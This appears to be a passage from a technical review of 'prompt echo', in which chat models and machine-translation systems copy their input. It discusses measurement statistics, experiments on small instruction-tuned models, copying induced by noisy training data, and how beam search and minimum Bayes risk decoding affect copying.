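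Napoles and colleagues built the JFLEG collection from less fluent writing, and its correctors changed 86% of the sentences. They used GLEU, a metric related to BLEU. *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that GLEU deducts credit for word sequences that a system kept but should have corrected. Unchanged text still scored 38.2 on GLEU, compared with 55.3 for human corrections. Unchanged text scored 0 on a metric that scores only the changes.

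Some of the systems' copies were plainly wrong. A translation-based system called NUS returned "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly" unchanged. NUS left 31% of sentences alone and the human correctors left 14%, so at least 17% of its replies were copies of sentences that a person would have altered. A tester who has to use an editing task can count copies only for sentences that every human corrector changed.

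### Separate rates for different kinds of copying

Copying can also take forms that a text comparison would miss. Bi, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *NSW-EPNews*, asked two commercial models to forecast electricity prices in New South Wales, Australia. Each prompt contained the 48 half-hourly prices from one day, and the model had to supply the 48 prices for the next. Bi and colleagues counted four kinds of failure:

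- **Echoing:** at least ten predicted prices are identical to prices in the history.
- **Trivial transformation:** adding or subtracting one constant from the historical prices gives at least 20 of the predicted prices.
- **Degenerate copying:** the same price appears more than five times in the forecast.
- **Format violation:** the scoring program cannot read the reply as a list of prices.

The table gives the percentage of replies with each failure over the full ten years of data (about 3,600 prompts). Prompts not marked "prices only" also included news summaries and temperatures.

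| Model and prompt | Echoing | Trivial transformation | Degenerate copying | Format violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prices only | 95.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, news and temperatures | 88.1 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning steps | 55.1 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o, with worked examples | 47.1 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, with both | 60.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, news and temperatures | 14.6 | 1.1 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
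| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with reasoning steps | 22.3 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with worked examples | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with both | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 36.6 |

When Bi and colleagues added worked examples, GPT-4o's echoing fell by almost half, but trivial transformations rose from 0.7% to 10.0%. Counting only identical prices would have overstated the improvement.

The 95.3% is easy to misread, however, because ten prices are only about a fifth of the forecast, and the published pseudocode counts a match with any price in the history, whatever the time of day. Prices also repeat. In the example Bi and colleagues print, two prices each appear five times in one day.

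The pseudocode and the written definition of a trivial transformation also differ, and the published rates don't show which one the program followed. The pseudocode allows the constant to be zero, so a reply with 20 prices copied in their original positions would count as both a trivial transformation and an echo. If the program worked that way, GPT-4o's 0.7% rate of trivial transformations means that hardly any of its echoes copied that many prices in place. If the program required a positive constant, as the written definition does, many of the echoes could be complete copies.

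Format violations can also lower the echoing rate, because the program did not check unreadable replies for echoing, but Bi and colleagues still divided by the total number of prompts. For Gemini with reasoning steps, 22.3% of all replies were counted as echoes, which is about 32% of the readable ones.

Bi and colleagues take echoing as a sign that the model is not truly reasoning about future prices. That is hard to establish from this task, because yesterday's prices are a sensible first guess at today's. With news and temperatures in the prompt, GPT-4o's average error on the most recent half of the data was 53.6 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, slightly better than the 54.6 of ARIMA, a standard statistical method. On the most recent tenth, GPT-4o did worse, with an error of 98.3 against ARIMA's 89.1. It echoed in over 85% of replies in both periods, so it could echo often and still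 forecast fairly competitively.

### How many prompts and replies

Under greedy decoding, a model should give the same reply to the same prompt every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Repeating the prompt adds almost nothing, and a larger test needs more prompts. At higher temperatures, several replies per prompt show how often that prompt leads to a copy. If the chance of a copy is *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *k* replies is

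1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each reply has a 1% chance of copying the prompt, the chance of at least one copy is about 10% in ten replies and 18% in 20. A tester who reports that a model "echoed" a prompt therefore needs to give the number of attempts. The number of attempts also matters if the tester selects prompts by trying them out first. Okulska and colleagues kept a prompt for one of their sets if at least one of ten replies copied a long stretch of it. Some prompts will pass such a screen by luck, so the copy rate will tend to be lower when the tester runs them again.

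Twenty replies to one prompt are also weaker evidence than single replies to 20 prompts, since a prompt that produces one copy is likely to produce more. A standard correction estimates the effective number of independent replies as

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the total number of replies and *ρ* measures how similar the results for one prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Okulska and colleagues used two sets of 384 prompts and drew 20 replies to each prompt at temperature 1.0, so each model gave 7,680 replies per set. If *ρ* were 0.5, the replies to one set would be worth about 730 independent ones. It helps to report the share of prompts that produced any copy alongside the share of replies that were copies, because 20 copies from a single prompt and 20 copies from 20 prompts give the same copy rate.

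At temperatures of 0.3 and 0, they drew one reply per prompt, so a single echo in a set of 384 prompts changes the rate by 0.26 percentage points. One echo in 384 independent prompts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 1.4% for the true rate.

Finding no echoes doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no echoes in 384 independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^384. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.8%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above that. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives approximately the same limit, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without an echo. These limits apply only to prompts like those in the sample, and testing ordinary requests gives little information about the rate for strange ones.

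Comparing familiar and unfamiliar prompts takes even larger samples. Suppose a model echoes 2 of 384 familiar prompts and 6 of 384 unfamiliar ones. The rate is three times as high for unfamiliar prompts, but a gap at least this large in either direction would occur nearly 30% of the time if there were no real difference. A tester would need roughly 1,550 prompts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 0.5% to 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level.

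## How often small chat models echo a prompt, and what drives it

The most direct counts of prompt echo come from Okulska and colleagues, who wanted to know whether models echo because they have memorised similar text or because of their internal copying mechanism. They tested six instruction-tuned models, all small by current standards: Qwen3.5 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3n E4B, SmolLM2 1.7B, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B. The number before the B is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. The exception is Gemma 3n E4B, which has about 8 billion parameters but needs about as much memory as a 4-billion model. They also tested versions of SmolLM2 and both OLMo-2 models compressed to about four bits per parameter to save memory.

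### Prompts without a request

The study uses two sets of 384 prompts each. For set A, each model wrote short passages, such as explanatory paragraphs, code snippets, tutorials and problem statements. Okulska and colleagues then prompted each model with its own passages and collected ten replies to each passage at temperature 0.9. They kept a passage if at least one reply contained an unbroken copy of 40% or more of it, and continued until they had 64 passages from each model.

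Set B came from a loop in which each reply became the next prompt. Suppose the first request is for tips on growing tomatoes. The model's tips then come back to it as a new message, with no record of the original request, and it might reply, "These are great tips! Would you like me to add anything?" When that reply comes back as a prompt, the user seems to be offering help to the assistant. Okulska and colleagues ran 64 of these loops for each model, with ten rounds in each, and kept the tenth reply as the prompt. They report that echoes mostly appeared after the first round, once the user's messages had started to sound like a helpful assistant.

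Set B is therefore out-of-distribution in the speaker's role, although the models often produce this kind of text. Okulska and colleagues describe no screening for this set, but the loop probably favors messages that are easy to echo. If a model echoes its prompt, the next prompt is identical, so a chain that reaches such a message will tend to stay there.

Neither set looks much like what people usually send to a chatbot. Many of the prompts contain no request, and a message that is only a paragraph about tomatoes has no obviously correct answer. One reply that Okulska and colleagues print is a request for clarification, which is probably as good a response as any.

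Okulska and colleagues also made a control set of 128 prompts, set C. They produced it in the same way as set A but kept a passage only if none of the test replies opened with an echo.

### Echo rates

Every model received every prompt in sets A and B, whichever model had written it. The table gives the percentage of replies that opened with at least 40% of the prompt.

| Model | Set A, temperature 1 | Set A, temperature 0 | Set B, temperature 1 | Set B, temperature 0 |
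|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.26 | 1.13 | 3.65 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.03 | 2.34 | 8.95 | 9.11 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.56 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.38 | 1.04 | 0.29 | 1.56 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.63 | 5.73 | 2.27 | 12.50 |
| OLMo-2 1B, compressed | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 1.04 |
| OLMo-2 13B, compressed | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, compressed | 4.87 | 10.16 | 5.51 | 15.36 |

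None of these models "simply repeats" its input, even on prompts that favour echoing. The highest rate was 15.36%, for the compressed SmolLM2, which echoed 59 of the 384 prompts in set B under greedy decoding. At the low end, Qwen3.5 4B echoed about seven times in 15,360 replies at temperature 1.

As Okulska and colleagues note, the rates do not measure how often the models echo in ordinary use. The researchers picked the prompts in set A because a model had already copied from them. Even so, the rates on set A are surprisingly low. If each model had echoed its own 64 prompts in one reply out of ten, those echoes alone would have given it a rate of about 1.7% at temperature 1, and all six uncompressed models scored below that. Some prompts probably passed the screening by luck. The screening also accepted a copied passage anywhere in a reply, whereas the experiment counted only copies at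 the start, so a reply such as "Here is an improved version:" followed by most of the text would have passed the screening but not counted as an echo in the experiment.

Echoing was more common at temperature 0 than at temperature 1 in 15 of the 18 comparisons, so for some prompts the copy is not a rare accident of random sampling. Temperature also affects how much of the prompt is copied. On set B, Gemma echoed about 9% of the time at both settings. Nearly all of its echoes were complete at temperature 0, but none of the nearly 700 at temperature 1 were. Random sampling gives a copy many chances to diverge from the prompt, but the absence of any complete echoes is still surprising.

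At temperature 1, compression raised the average echo rate across both sets from 1.95% to 5.19% for SmolLM2 and from about 0.3% to 1.0% for the larger OLMo-2, but lowered it from 0.61% to 0.38% for the smaller OLMo-2. The compressed models also ran on different software, which might account for some of the difference. Size had no consistent effect in OLMo-2, the only family with models of different sizes, since both models echoed 1.56% of set B at temperature 0.

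At temperature 0, eight of the nine models echoed more often on set B, where the user speaks like an assistant, than on set A. At temperature 1, only four did. Okulska and colleagues also selected the two sets differently, and the prompts differ in content, so the gap at temperature 0 can't be attributed to the role alone. A fairer test would put the same sentence in both roles, for example by having the user either write "Let me know if you need anything else" or ask the assistant to translate it.

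The study also doesn't include a set of ordinary requests, so it can't show whether echoing increases as prompts become less familiar, which is the second of the three claims in the popular argument.

### Overlap with training data

The second experiment addresses that question more directly. The developers of OLMo-2 and SmolLM2 have published their instruction-tuning data, so Okulska and colleagues could search it for the prompts that these models echoed. They counted a match if the first five words of a prompt appeared together anywhere in a training document.

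In both models, echoed prompts had a match more often than control prompts did. The rates were 32.63% for echoed prompts and 9.38% for controls in OLMo-2, and 26.33% and 17.97% in SmolLM2. We would expect the opposite if unfamiliarity caused echoing.

This evidence against the popular explanation is not very strong. A five-word match is a poor measure of how familiar the whole prompt is, because an opening such as "Here is an example of" could appear in thousands of unrelated documents. The SmolLM2 gap might also be mostly chance. Only 23 of the 128 controls matched, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 12% to 26%.

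The controls are also not quite comparable with the echoed prompts, because they all came from the procedure used for set A, while the echoed prompts came from both sets. Prompts in set B tend to open like an assistant's reply, and instruction-tuning data is full of such replies. Some of the extra matches may therefore reflect the mixture of prompts rather than a link between overlap and echoing. Comparing echoed and unechoed prompts within set B would remove this problem. The search also left out the much larger body of text the models trained on before instruction tuning.

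Okulska and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation does not explain the echoes well. About two-thirds of the prompts that OLMo-2 echoed had no match, even on this generous test.

### Forcing the first few tokens

An induction head can continue a copy but needs something to match before it can begin. To separate starting a copy from continuing one, Okulska and colleagues took the control prompts, inserted the first two, three or five tokens of each prompt at the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue with random sampling. The table shows the percentage of replies that became echoes.

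| Model | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.7 | 24.3 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 10.6 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 16.1 | 31.0 | 39.9 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 1.7 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11.7 | 20.3 | 26.1 |
| OLMo-2 1B, compressed | 4.1 | 17.3 | 23.8 |
| OLMo-2 13B, compressed | 6.7 | 16.7 | 21.8 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, compressed | 22.3 | 30.5 | 35.4 |

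Without forced tokens, Qwen almost never echoed the prompt, but after five forced tokens it continued the copy as often as Gemma, which had echoed nearly 9% of set B at the same temperature. Qwen's low rate in the first experiment is therefore due to rarely starting a copy, not to being unable to continue one. If unfamiliar prompts do cause echoes, they presumably do so by making a model more likely to produce those first few tokens.

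The compressed OLMo-2 models were around three times as likely as the uncompressed ones to continue a copy after its first five tokens, although compression had made the smaller model less likely to start echoing spontaneously. So compression, or the software used with it, may affect starting a copy differently from continuing one.

Two missing controls make the percentages harder to interpret. Okulska and colleagues do not report a run with no forced tokens. The echo rate in such a run should be close to zero, given how they chose the control prompts, but a prompt that one model never echoed in the screening might still trigger echoing in another. They also did not force the same openings with the prompt removed. The prompts are model-written passages, often on common subjects, so a reply that begins "Photosynthesis is the process by which" might match part of the passage just because explanations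 of photosynthesis usually continue that way. A run without the prompt would show how much of the overlap comes from copying.

Most replies did not become echoes even after five forced tokens. A model can start repeating the prompt and then write something else.

### Switching off copying heads

The fourth experiment tested whether echoes depend on induction heads. Okulska and colleagues ranked the attention heads in each uncompressed model by how strongly they followed earlier repetitions in random text. They then repeated the first experiment at temperature 1 with the top 8 heads switched off, with the top 16 off, and, for comparison, with 16 random heads off. The table gives the number of echoes in 15,360 replies.

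| Model | No heads off | Top 8 off | Top 16 off | 16 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96 | 7 | 2 | 43 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 764 | 1 | 0 | 715 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 109 | 1 | 0 | 86 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 53 | 6 | 2 | 54 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 302 | 11 | 6 | 226 |

Turning off the top 8 copying heads cut echoes across all the models from 1,334 to 27. This is the best evidence in the study, and it is clearest in Gemma, which produced 764 echoes normally, 715 with 16 random heads off, and one with the top 8 copying heads off.

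Switching off random heads also reduced echoing in five of the six models. Some of these reductions may be noise. With no heads off, OLMo-2 1B echoed 109 times in this experiment but roughly 93 times under the same conditions in the first, so its count of 86 with random heads off is not much of a change. Noise is less likely to explain the result for Llama, which echoed about 91 times in the first experiment and 96 in this one with no heads off, but only 43 times with random heads off. Perhaps the random choice included a head that helps with copying, or removing any 16 heads disturbs Llama enough to change many of its replies. Testing several random sets of heads in each model would help to settle this.

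The drop in echoes also doesn't show whether the models' replies improved. Induction heads help a model use its prompt in general, so removing them may have stopped the echoes by damaging the model, since even a model that produced nonsense would have an echo rate of zero. Okulska and colleagues do not report the quality of the remaining replies, so it is too early to treat ablation as a fix for echoing. Ablations that separate copying words from handling their meaning can show more about what the heads do.

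### How an echo might start

Neither experiment isolates how an echo begins, which Okulska and colleagues leave to future work. In the third, the researchers supplied the beginning themselves. In the fourth, they switched off the heads for the entire reply and counted only copies that reached 40% of the prompt, so a model could have started just as many copies but failed to continue them.

Echoes may start by coincidence. Chat models open their replies with a fairly small set of phrases, such as "Here is" or "I'm glad". If a prompt opens with the same phrase as an ordinary reply, their first few tokens will match, and induction heads can then copy the rest of the prompt. This would explain why assistant-like prompts might be easy to echo, and why echoed prompts share more openings with instruction-tuning data. A prompt would then cause an echo because it resembles what the model usually writes,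 which is almost the opposite of the popular account that models echo prompts unlike their training data.

This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test. A researcher could measure how likely each model is to open its replies to unrelated prompts with the first few tokens of a given prompt, and check whether that probability predicts which prompts it echoes. The researcher could also change only the opening words of an often-echoed prompt. If models echo "I'm glad you liked the recipe" but not "Good to hear you liked the recipe", the opening matters more than how strange the message is.

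### Copying on an instruction-following test

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, measured echoing on prompts that do contain instructions. Their training method rewards a model according to how well a second model can guess the instruction from the reply. Restating the instruction would make it easy to guess, so they checked whether the training had encouraged this. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO, which reasons before it answers, on prompts from the IFBench benchmark.

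Complete copies of the prompt fell from 5.3% of responses before training to 2.3% after, and partial copies fell from 29.3% to 20.3%. Paraphrases hardly changed, from 34.3% to 35.3%. IFBench has 300 prompts, so there were about 16 complete copies before training and 7 after. That difference could be chance, but the training at least did not make copying more common.

Some IFBench prompts ask for copying, which complicates these numbers. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which adds 58 kinds of constraint to real users' requests. Three of them require the model to repeat text. It must either repeat the request with its first word changed and not answer it, output a particular sentence and ignore everything else, or copy the words between two positions. If the constraints are spread evenly, about 15 prompts contain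 one of these three.

None of the three requires repeating the whole prompt unchanged, so a correct reply should not count as a complete copy under a strict rule. Under a looser rule, a reply that repeated the request without changing the first word might well count as one. Partial copies are a bigger problem, because a correct reply to any of the three will contain part of the prompt. The same is true of several other constraints, such as one that gives the model a template with headings to fill in. Wang, Brahman and colleagues do not mention excluding such prompts, give no minimum length for a partial copy, and do not state whether they counted copies in the model's reasoning. The 29.3% is therefore not comparable with the rates that Okulska and colleagues report.

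Many of the responses that copied the prompt may also have answered it properly. Wang, Brahman and colleagues observe that responses that begin by repeating the instruction are often high quality and follow it well.

IFBench still helps test the claim about unfamiliar prompts, because Pyatkin and colleagues designed its constraints to be unlike those in IFEval, an older benchmark that many models had largely mastered. Before the new training, OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO satisfied 75.4% of IFEval prompts but only 18.8% of IFBench prompts. It failed on around 244 of the 300 IFBench prompts and copied the complete prompt on about 16, so at most one failure in 15 was a complete copy. When this model failed to follow an unfamiliar instruction, it usually did something other than repeat the prompt.

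IFEval could also provide the familiar constraints for a comparison with the new ones in IFBench. Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested their models on both but report copying only for IFBench. If a researcher removed every prompt that asks for copying, then counted copies in the IFEval responses with the same rule, the comparison would show whether copying rises when the constraints are new.

### Larger models

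There seems to be no published rate of verbatim echoes for the largest current models. Dai and Fan counted unusable replies from a wide range of models, but their count mixes echoes with other faults, and the models' task, counting symbols, was very specific. Small models may echo more than large ones, or different prompts may trigger echoes in each.

Large models do repeat text in other ways. *ProactBench* (2026) classifies the failures of eight models on one of its tests, and repetition made up 69% of GPT-5.5's failures (not of all its replies). GPT-5.5 mostly restated work it had just finished, rather than the user's prompt, when the test required something new.

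The word "echoing" also has a different meaning in research on AI agents. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate as customer and seller, for example over a hotel room. They say an agent echoes when it abandons its own role and takes on its partner's, as when the customer starts talking like the seller. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model, and GPT-5 had the lowest average rate among the reasoning models. An agent can switch roles without repeating any text, so these percentages don't measure prompt echo.

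This somewhat resembles set B, though, because in both cases a conversation gives the model a role that it rarely has in training. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that models playing customers took on the seller's role more often than the reverse, and suggest that training data may emphasise the business side of such conversations. Larger models did not always switch roles less often. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 11.5%, lower than many much larger commercial models.

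Okulska and colleagues have released their prompts and code, so running set B on a large model would be fairly easy. Adding a few hundred ordinary requests of similar length would provide the comparison the original study lacks.

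## Checking training data and decoding as causes: the case of translation

Few people outside the companies that build large chat models can change the training data, so it is hard to test whether the data causes copying. Translation systems are easier to study because many are small enough for researchers to train repeatedly. These systems are trained on pairs of sentences, each a source and its translation, and researchers can replace some of the translations with copies of the source to see how the output changes. Copying is also fairly easy to score, because a system translating a German sentence into English should copy only names, numbers and a few words that the two languages share.

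A system that translates in only one direction receives just the sentence to translate, with no instruction. If it returns the sentence unchanged, it can't have misunderstood a request, so the cause must be something else, such as the training data or the method of choosing the output.

### Untranslated sentences in the training data

Copy noise consists of training pairs whose target is an unchanged copy of the source. It often comes from websites whose owners translated only part of the text and left menus or copyright notices in the original language. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, read 200 pairs from a raw German–English web crawl and found that 4% were untranslated.

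They then took a clean German–English corpus and added German sentences paired with themselves. They used this data to train a neural network and an older statistical system that assembles translations from a list of phrase pairs. The table gives each system's BLEU score, out of 100, against human translations.

| Copies added, as % of the clean corpus | Share of all training pairs | Neural system | Statistical system |
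|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| 20 | 16.7% | 5.6 | 23.8 |
| 50 | 33.3% | 3.2 | 23.4 |
| 100 | 50% | 3.2 | 21.1 |

In the 20% condition, 60% of the neural system's outputs were identical to the German input. The statistical system never produced more than one exact copy.

Khayrallah and Koehn also added English sentences paired with themselves to the training data. These pairs are equally clear examples of copying, but the neural system's score never fell below 26.7. The test sentences were German, so the system had probably learned to copy English and translate German. It copied input that resembled the copied sentences in its training data, which we would not expect if unfamiliarity caused the copying.

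Much less noise in the training data can also cause copying. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found that 1.1% to 2.0% of the sentence pairs in two standard training sets were copies, counting any pair whose two sentences shared at least half of their distinct words. Their English–French system returned copies for 2.6% of sentences under greedy decoding and 3.5% with a wider search. The system was otherwise good. Professional translators preferred its output to human translations in 46.4% of cases and the human version in 42.0%.

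To measure the effect, Ott and colleagues took English–German news commentary that contained no copies, randomly replaced a chosen share of the translations with the source sentences, and trained systems on the result. Replacing 1% lowered the score by 3.3 BLEU when the search was wide, a substantial loss given that their main English–German system scored 24.8. Replacing 10% more than halved the score for every search method except greedy decoding.

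These systems are old, and developers can easily filter out exact copies. The experiments are still useful because they show that a small fault in the training data can cause a lot of copying.

### Why a rare copy can be the most probable output

Even a model that has learned its training data perfectly can return copies far more often than the data contains them. Suppose that a share *e* of the training targets are copies, and that a sentence has *n* good translations, all equally likely. The copy has probability *e*, and each good translation has probability (1 − *e*)/*n*. The copy is the most probable single output when

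*e* > (1 − *e*)/*n*, or equivalently *n* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If *e* is 1%, this happens once there are more than 99 good translations. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) rounds this threshold to 100. If *e* is 0.1%, it takes more than 999.

Many sentences have that many translations, since seven independent choices between two wordings give 2⁷ = 128. Ott and colleagues found that one stock sentence from the European Parliament, "(The President cut off the speaker)", occurred almost 800 times in the English–French training data, with 36 different translations. Real translations are not equally likely, so a more general condition is that the copy is more probable than any single translation.

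Drawing outputs at random from the model in this example would give a good translation 99% of the time. Always choosing the same model's most probable output would give a copy every time if there were more than 99 good translations.

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) extend the argument to instructions. A prompt may have an enormous number of good replies, but there is only one way to repeat it exactly. They searched exhaustively for the most probable reply of LLaMA-7B, a base model, to each of 1,000 instructions. That reply was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, and when it was not empty, it often repeated the prompt. For Guanaco, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, the most probable reply was often a piece of the prompt. The paper doesn't report how often either model repeated the prompt in this way. Few users would see these replies, since chat programs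 rarely search for the most probable complete reply.

This could also explain why unfamiliar prompts might produce more copies. If a model is less certain how to respond, it may spread its probability over more answers, making each less likely. The copy could then become the most probable output without its own probability changing. Ott and colleagues suggest something similar for translation, where their models spread probability too widely over possible sentences.

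### How beam search finds the copy

A program can rarely check every possible output, so translation systems typically use beam search. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the most probable. The number it keeps is the beam size, and a beam size of 1 is the same as greedy decoding.

In the English–French system, the first token of a copy had a low probability, close to the share of copies in the training data. After about three tokens, the model continued the copy with near certainty. A made-up example shows the consequence. Suppose that the copy and the best translation are both ten tokens long. The copy's first token has a probability of 0.01 and each later one 0.98. The translation's first token has a probability of 0.3 and each later one 0.6, because there are usually several reasonable ways to continue. Multiplying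 the token probabilities gives the probability of each output so far:

| Tokens so far | Best translation | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.98% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 0.94% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 0.89% |
| 8 | 0.84% | 0.87% |
| 10 | 0.30% | 0.83% |

Greedy decoding takes the translation's first token, so it can't produce the copy. A narrow beam will probably drop the copy early, while many partial translations are still more probable. A wider beam may keep it until the eighth token, when it becomes more probable than the best translation. The probabilities of all partial outputs of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 120 of them can be more probable than this copy at any step. A beam of 120 would therefore always keep it.

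Beam search does not explain every copy. Greedy decoding produced copies for 2.6% of sentences in the English–French system, and a beam of 20 added only 0.9 percentage points. Some of these sentences may have begun with a name, which makes it easier to start copying, and the rule based on shared words may have counted a few correct translations as copies because they consisted mostly of names.

### Choosing a typical output instead

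Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, compared two ways of choosing an output from the same models. One was beam search with a beam size of 5. The other, minimum Bayes risk decoding, draws a pool of outputs at random and returns the one most similar, on average, to the whole pool. If the pool is *s*₁, ..., *s*ₙ and *u* measures similarity, it returns the *s*ᵢ with the highest value of

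(1/*n*) Σⱼ *u*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ).

Suppose 10 outputs in a pool of 100 are copies and the rest are different translations. Suppose also that the similarity is 0.5 between two different translations, 0.1 between a translation and a copy, and 1 between identical texts. A copy's average similarity to the pool is then 0.19 and a translation's is about 0.47, so the method returns a translation, even if the copy is more probable than any single translation.

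When about 10% of the training pairs were copies, beam search returned copies for around 50% of sentences, while minimum Bayes risk decoding did so for under 10%. (The paper defines a copy by its overlap with the reference translation, presumably a mistake for the source sentence.) For Arabic to German, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored over 10 BLEU points higher than beam search when 5% to 25% of the training pairs were copies. So the models could translate many of the sentences that beam search copied. With clean training data, minimum Bayes risk decoding generally did no better than beam search.

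### Copying inherited from earlier training

Copying can also come from an earlier stage of training. In *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained one English–German system from scratch and another from mBART, a model that had learned to restore damaged text. Restoring text requires copying about 65% of the tokens, while translation requires copying less than 10%.

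After 100 training steps, the mBART-based system copied 89% of the words in its output from the source, while the other system copied none. By the end of training, the figures were 10.8% and 9.3%, compared with 8.5% in the human translations. The mBART-based system also made more copying errors, often by leaving names or titles in English. In one case it turned "Field Marshal" into "Feldherr Marshal".

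Even so, it translated better, scoring 29.4 BLEU against 28.3. Liu and colleagues then multiplied the probability of every word that appeared in the source by 0.7. Without any more training, this cut the share of copied words that were wrong from 27.6% to 16.8% and improved translation quality a little further.

### Unfamiliar language pairs and mixed languages

The copying in these experiments happened on ordinary sentences. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024) tested a less familiar task in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*. Their system was trained to translate between English and ten other languages, and they tested it on translating directly between pairs of those other languages, such as French to German, which it had never been trained to do.

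| Direction | Output in source language, beam 5 | Output in source language, beam 20 | Output in English, beam 5 | Output in English, beam 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to German | 29.4% | 45.5% | 10.5% | 17.2% |
| German to French | 11.1% | 22.8% | 11.8% | 18.5% |
| Estonian to Romanian | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Turkish to Gujarati | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.3% | 78.1% |
| Average of 12 directions | 6.8% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 20.3% |

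The French outputs in the French-to-German test were mostly close copies of the input, with an average similarity of 85.3 BLEU. But in half of the directions, under 2% of outputs were in the source language, even with the wider beam. All 12 directions were new to the system, so novelty alone can't explain the copying. On average, the system more often translated into English, its most common target language in training. Yang and colleagues also found that scoring partial outputs with a language identifier during beam search reduced the share of outputs in the wrong language from 22.9% to 7.7%.

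Some inputs are unfamiliar because they mix languages. *CoVoSwitch* (Kang, 2024) replaced phrases in English sentences with phrases from 13 other languages and had two small translation models, M2M-100 and NLLB-200, translate the results. When translating into Indonesian, M2M-100 left 33.8% of the English tokens untranslated, compared with about 27% when the whole input was in English. Mixing languages therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the copying.

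One of Kang's examples fits the popular account better. The input was "Wyau, llaeth and flour are the main gynhwysion crempogau", a half-Welsh sentence about pancake ingredients, to be translated into English. M2M-100, which is poor at Welsh, returned the sentence unchanged. NLLB-200, which is much better at Welsh, translated most of it but mistranslated "Wyau" (eggs) as "Whey".

But a model can translate a language poorly without copying it. M2M-100 translated Welsh, Tamil and Mongolian into English about equally poorly, scoring 9.4, 9.1 and 9.1. In the mixed sentences, it left about 30% of the Welsh tokens in its English output but almost none of the Tamil or Mongolian ones. Kang suspects the writing system matters. Welsh uses the same alphabet as English, so Welsh words may be easier for the model to continue in English text.

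### Large models and low-resource languages

Large language models now do much of the work of translation, and their translations are still worst in low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training. Recent studies of these languages mostly describe errors other than copying, which should be common if models simply repeated unfamiliar text.

The clearest examples are Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages in which models performed very badly in *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026). A preliminary analysis of translations into English found a lot of invented text. Some was unrelated to the source, some was on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, and some was added to a real translation. For conversations about medicine, the models sometimes invented the entire set of translations. They evidently could not translate the text, but they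 usually wrote something new instead of repeating the source.

In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 models on 22 language pairs. Models tended to score lower when text in the two languages used fewer of the distinct tokens in their vocabulary, and when the languages differed more in grammar. The unwanted output they describe is mainly explanation added to the translation. They chose the prompt that produced the cleanest translations, so their results may understate how often models depart from the task.

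Repetition is another common problem, but it usually means looping, where a translation repeats its own phrases rather than the prompt. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports many such translations. It also reports that 2,178 English sentences were badly mistranslated into Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them were badly mistranslated into each of the other target languages. The errors therefore depended on the language pair, not just on how strange the English sentences were.

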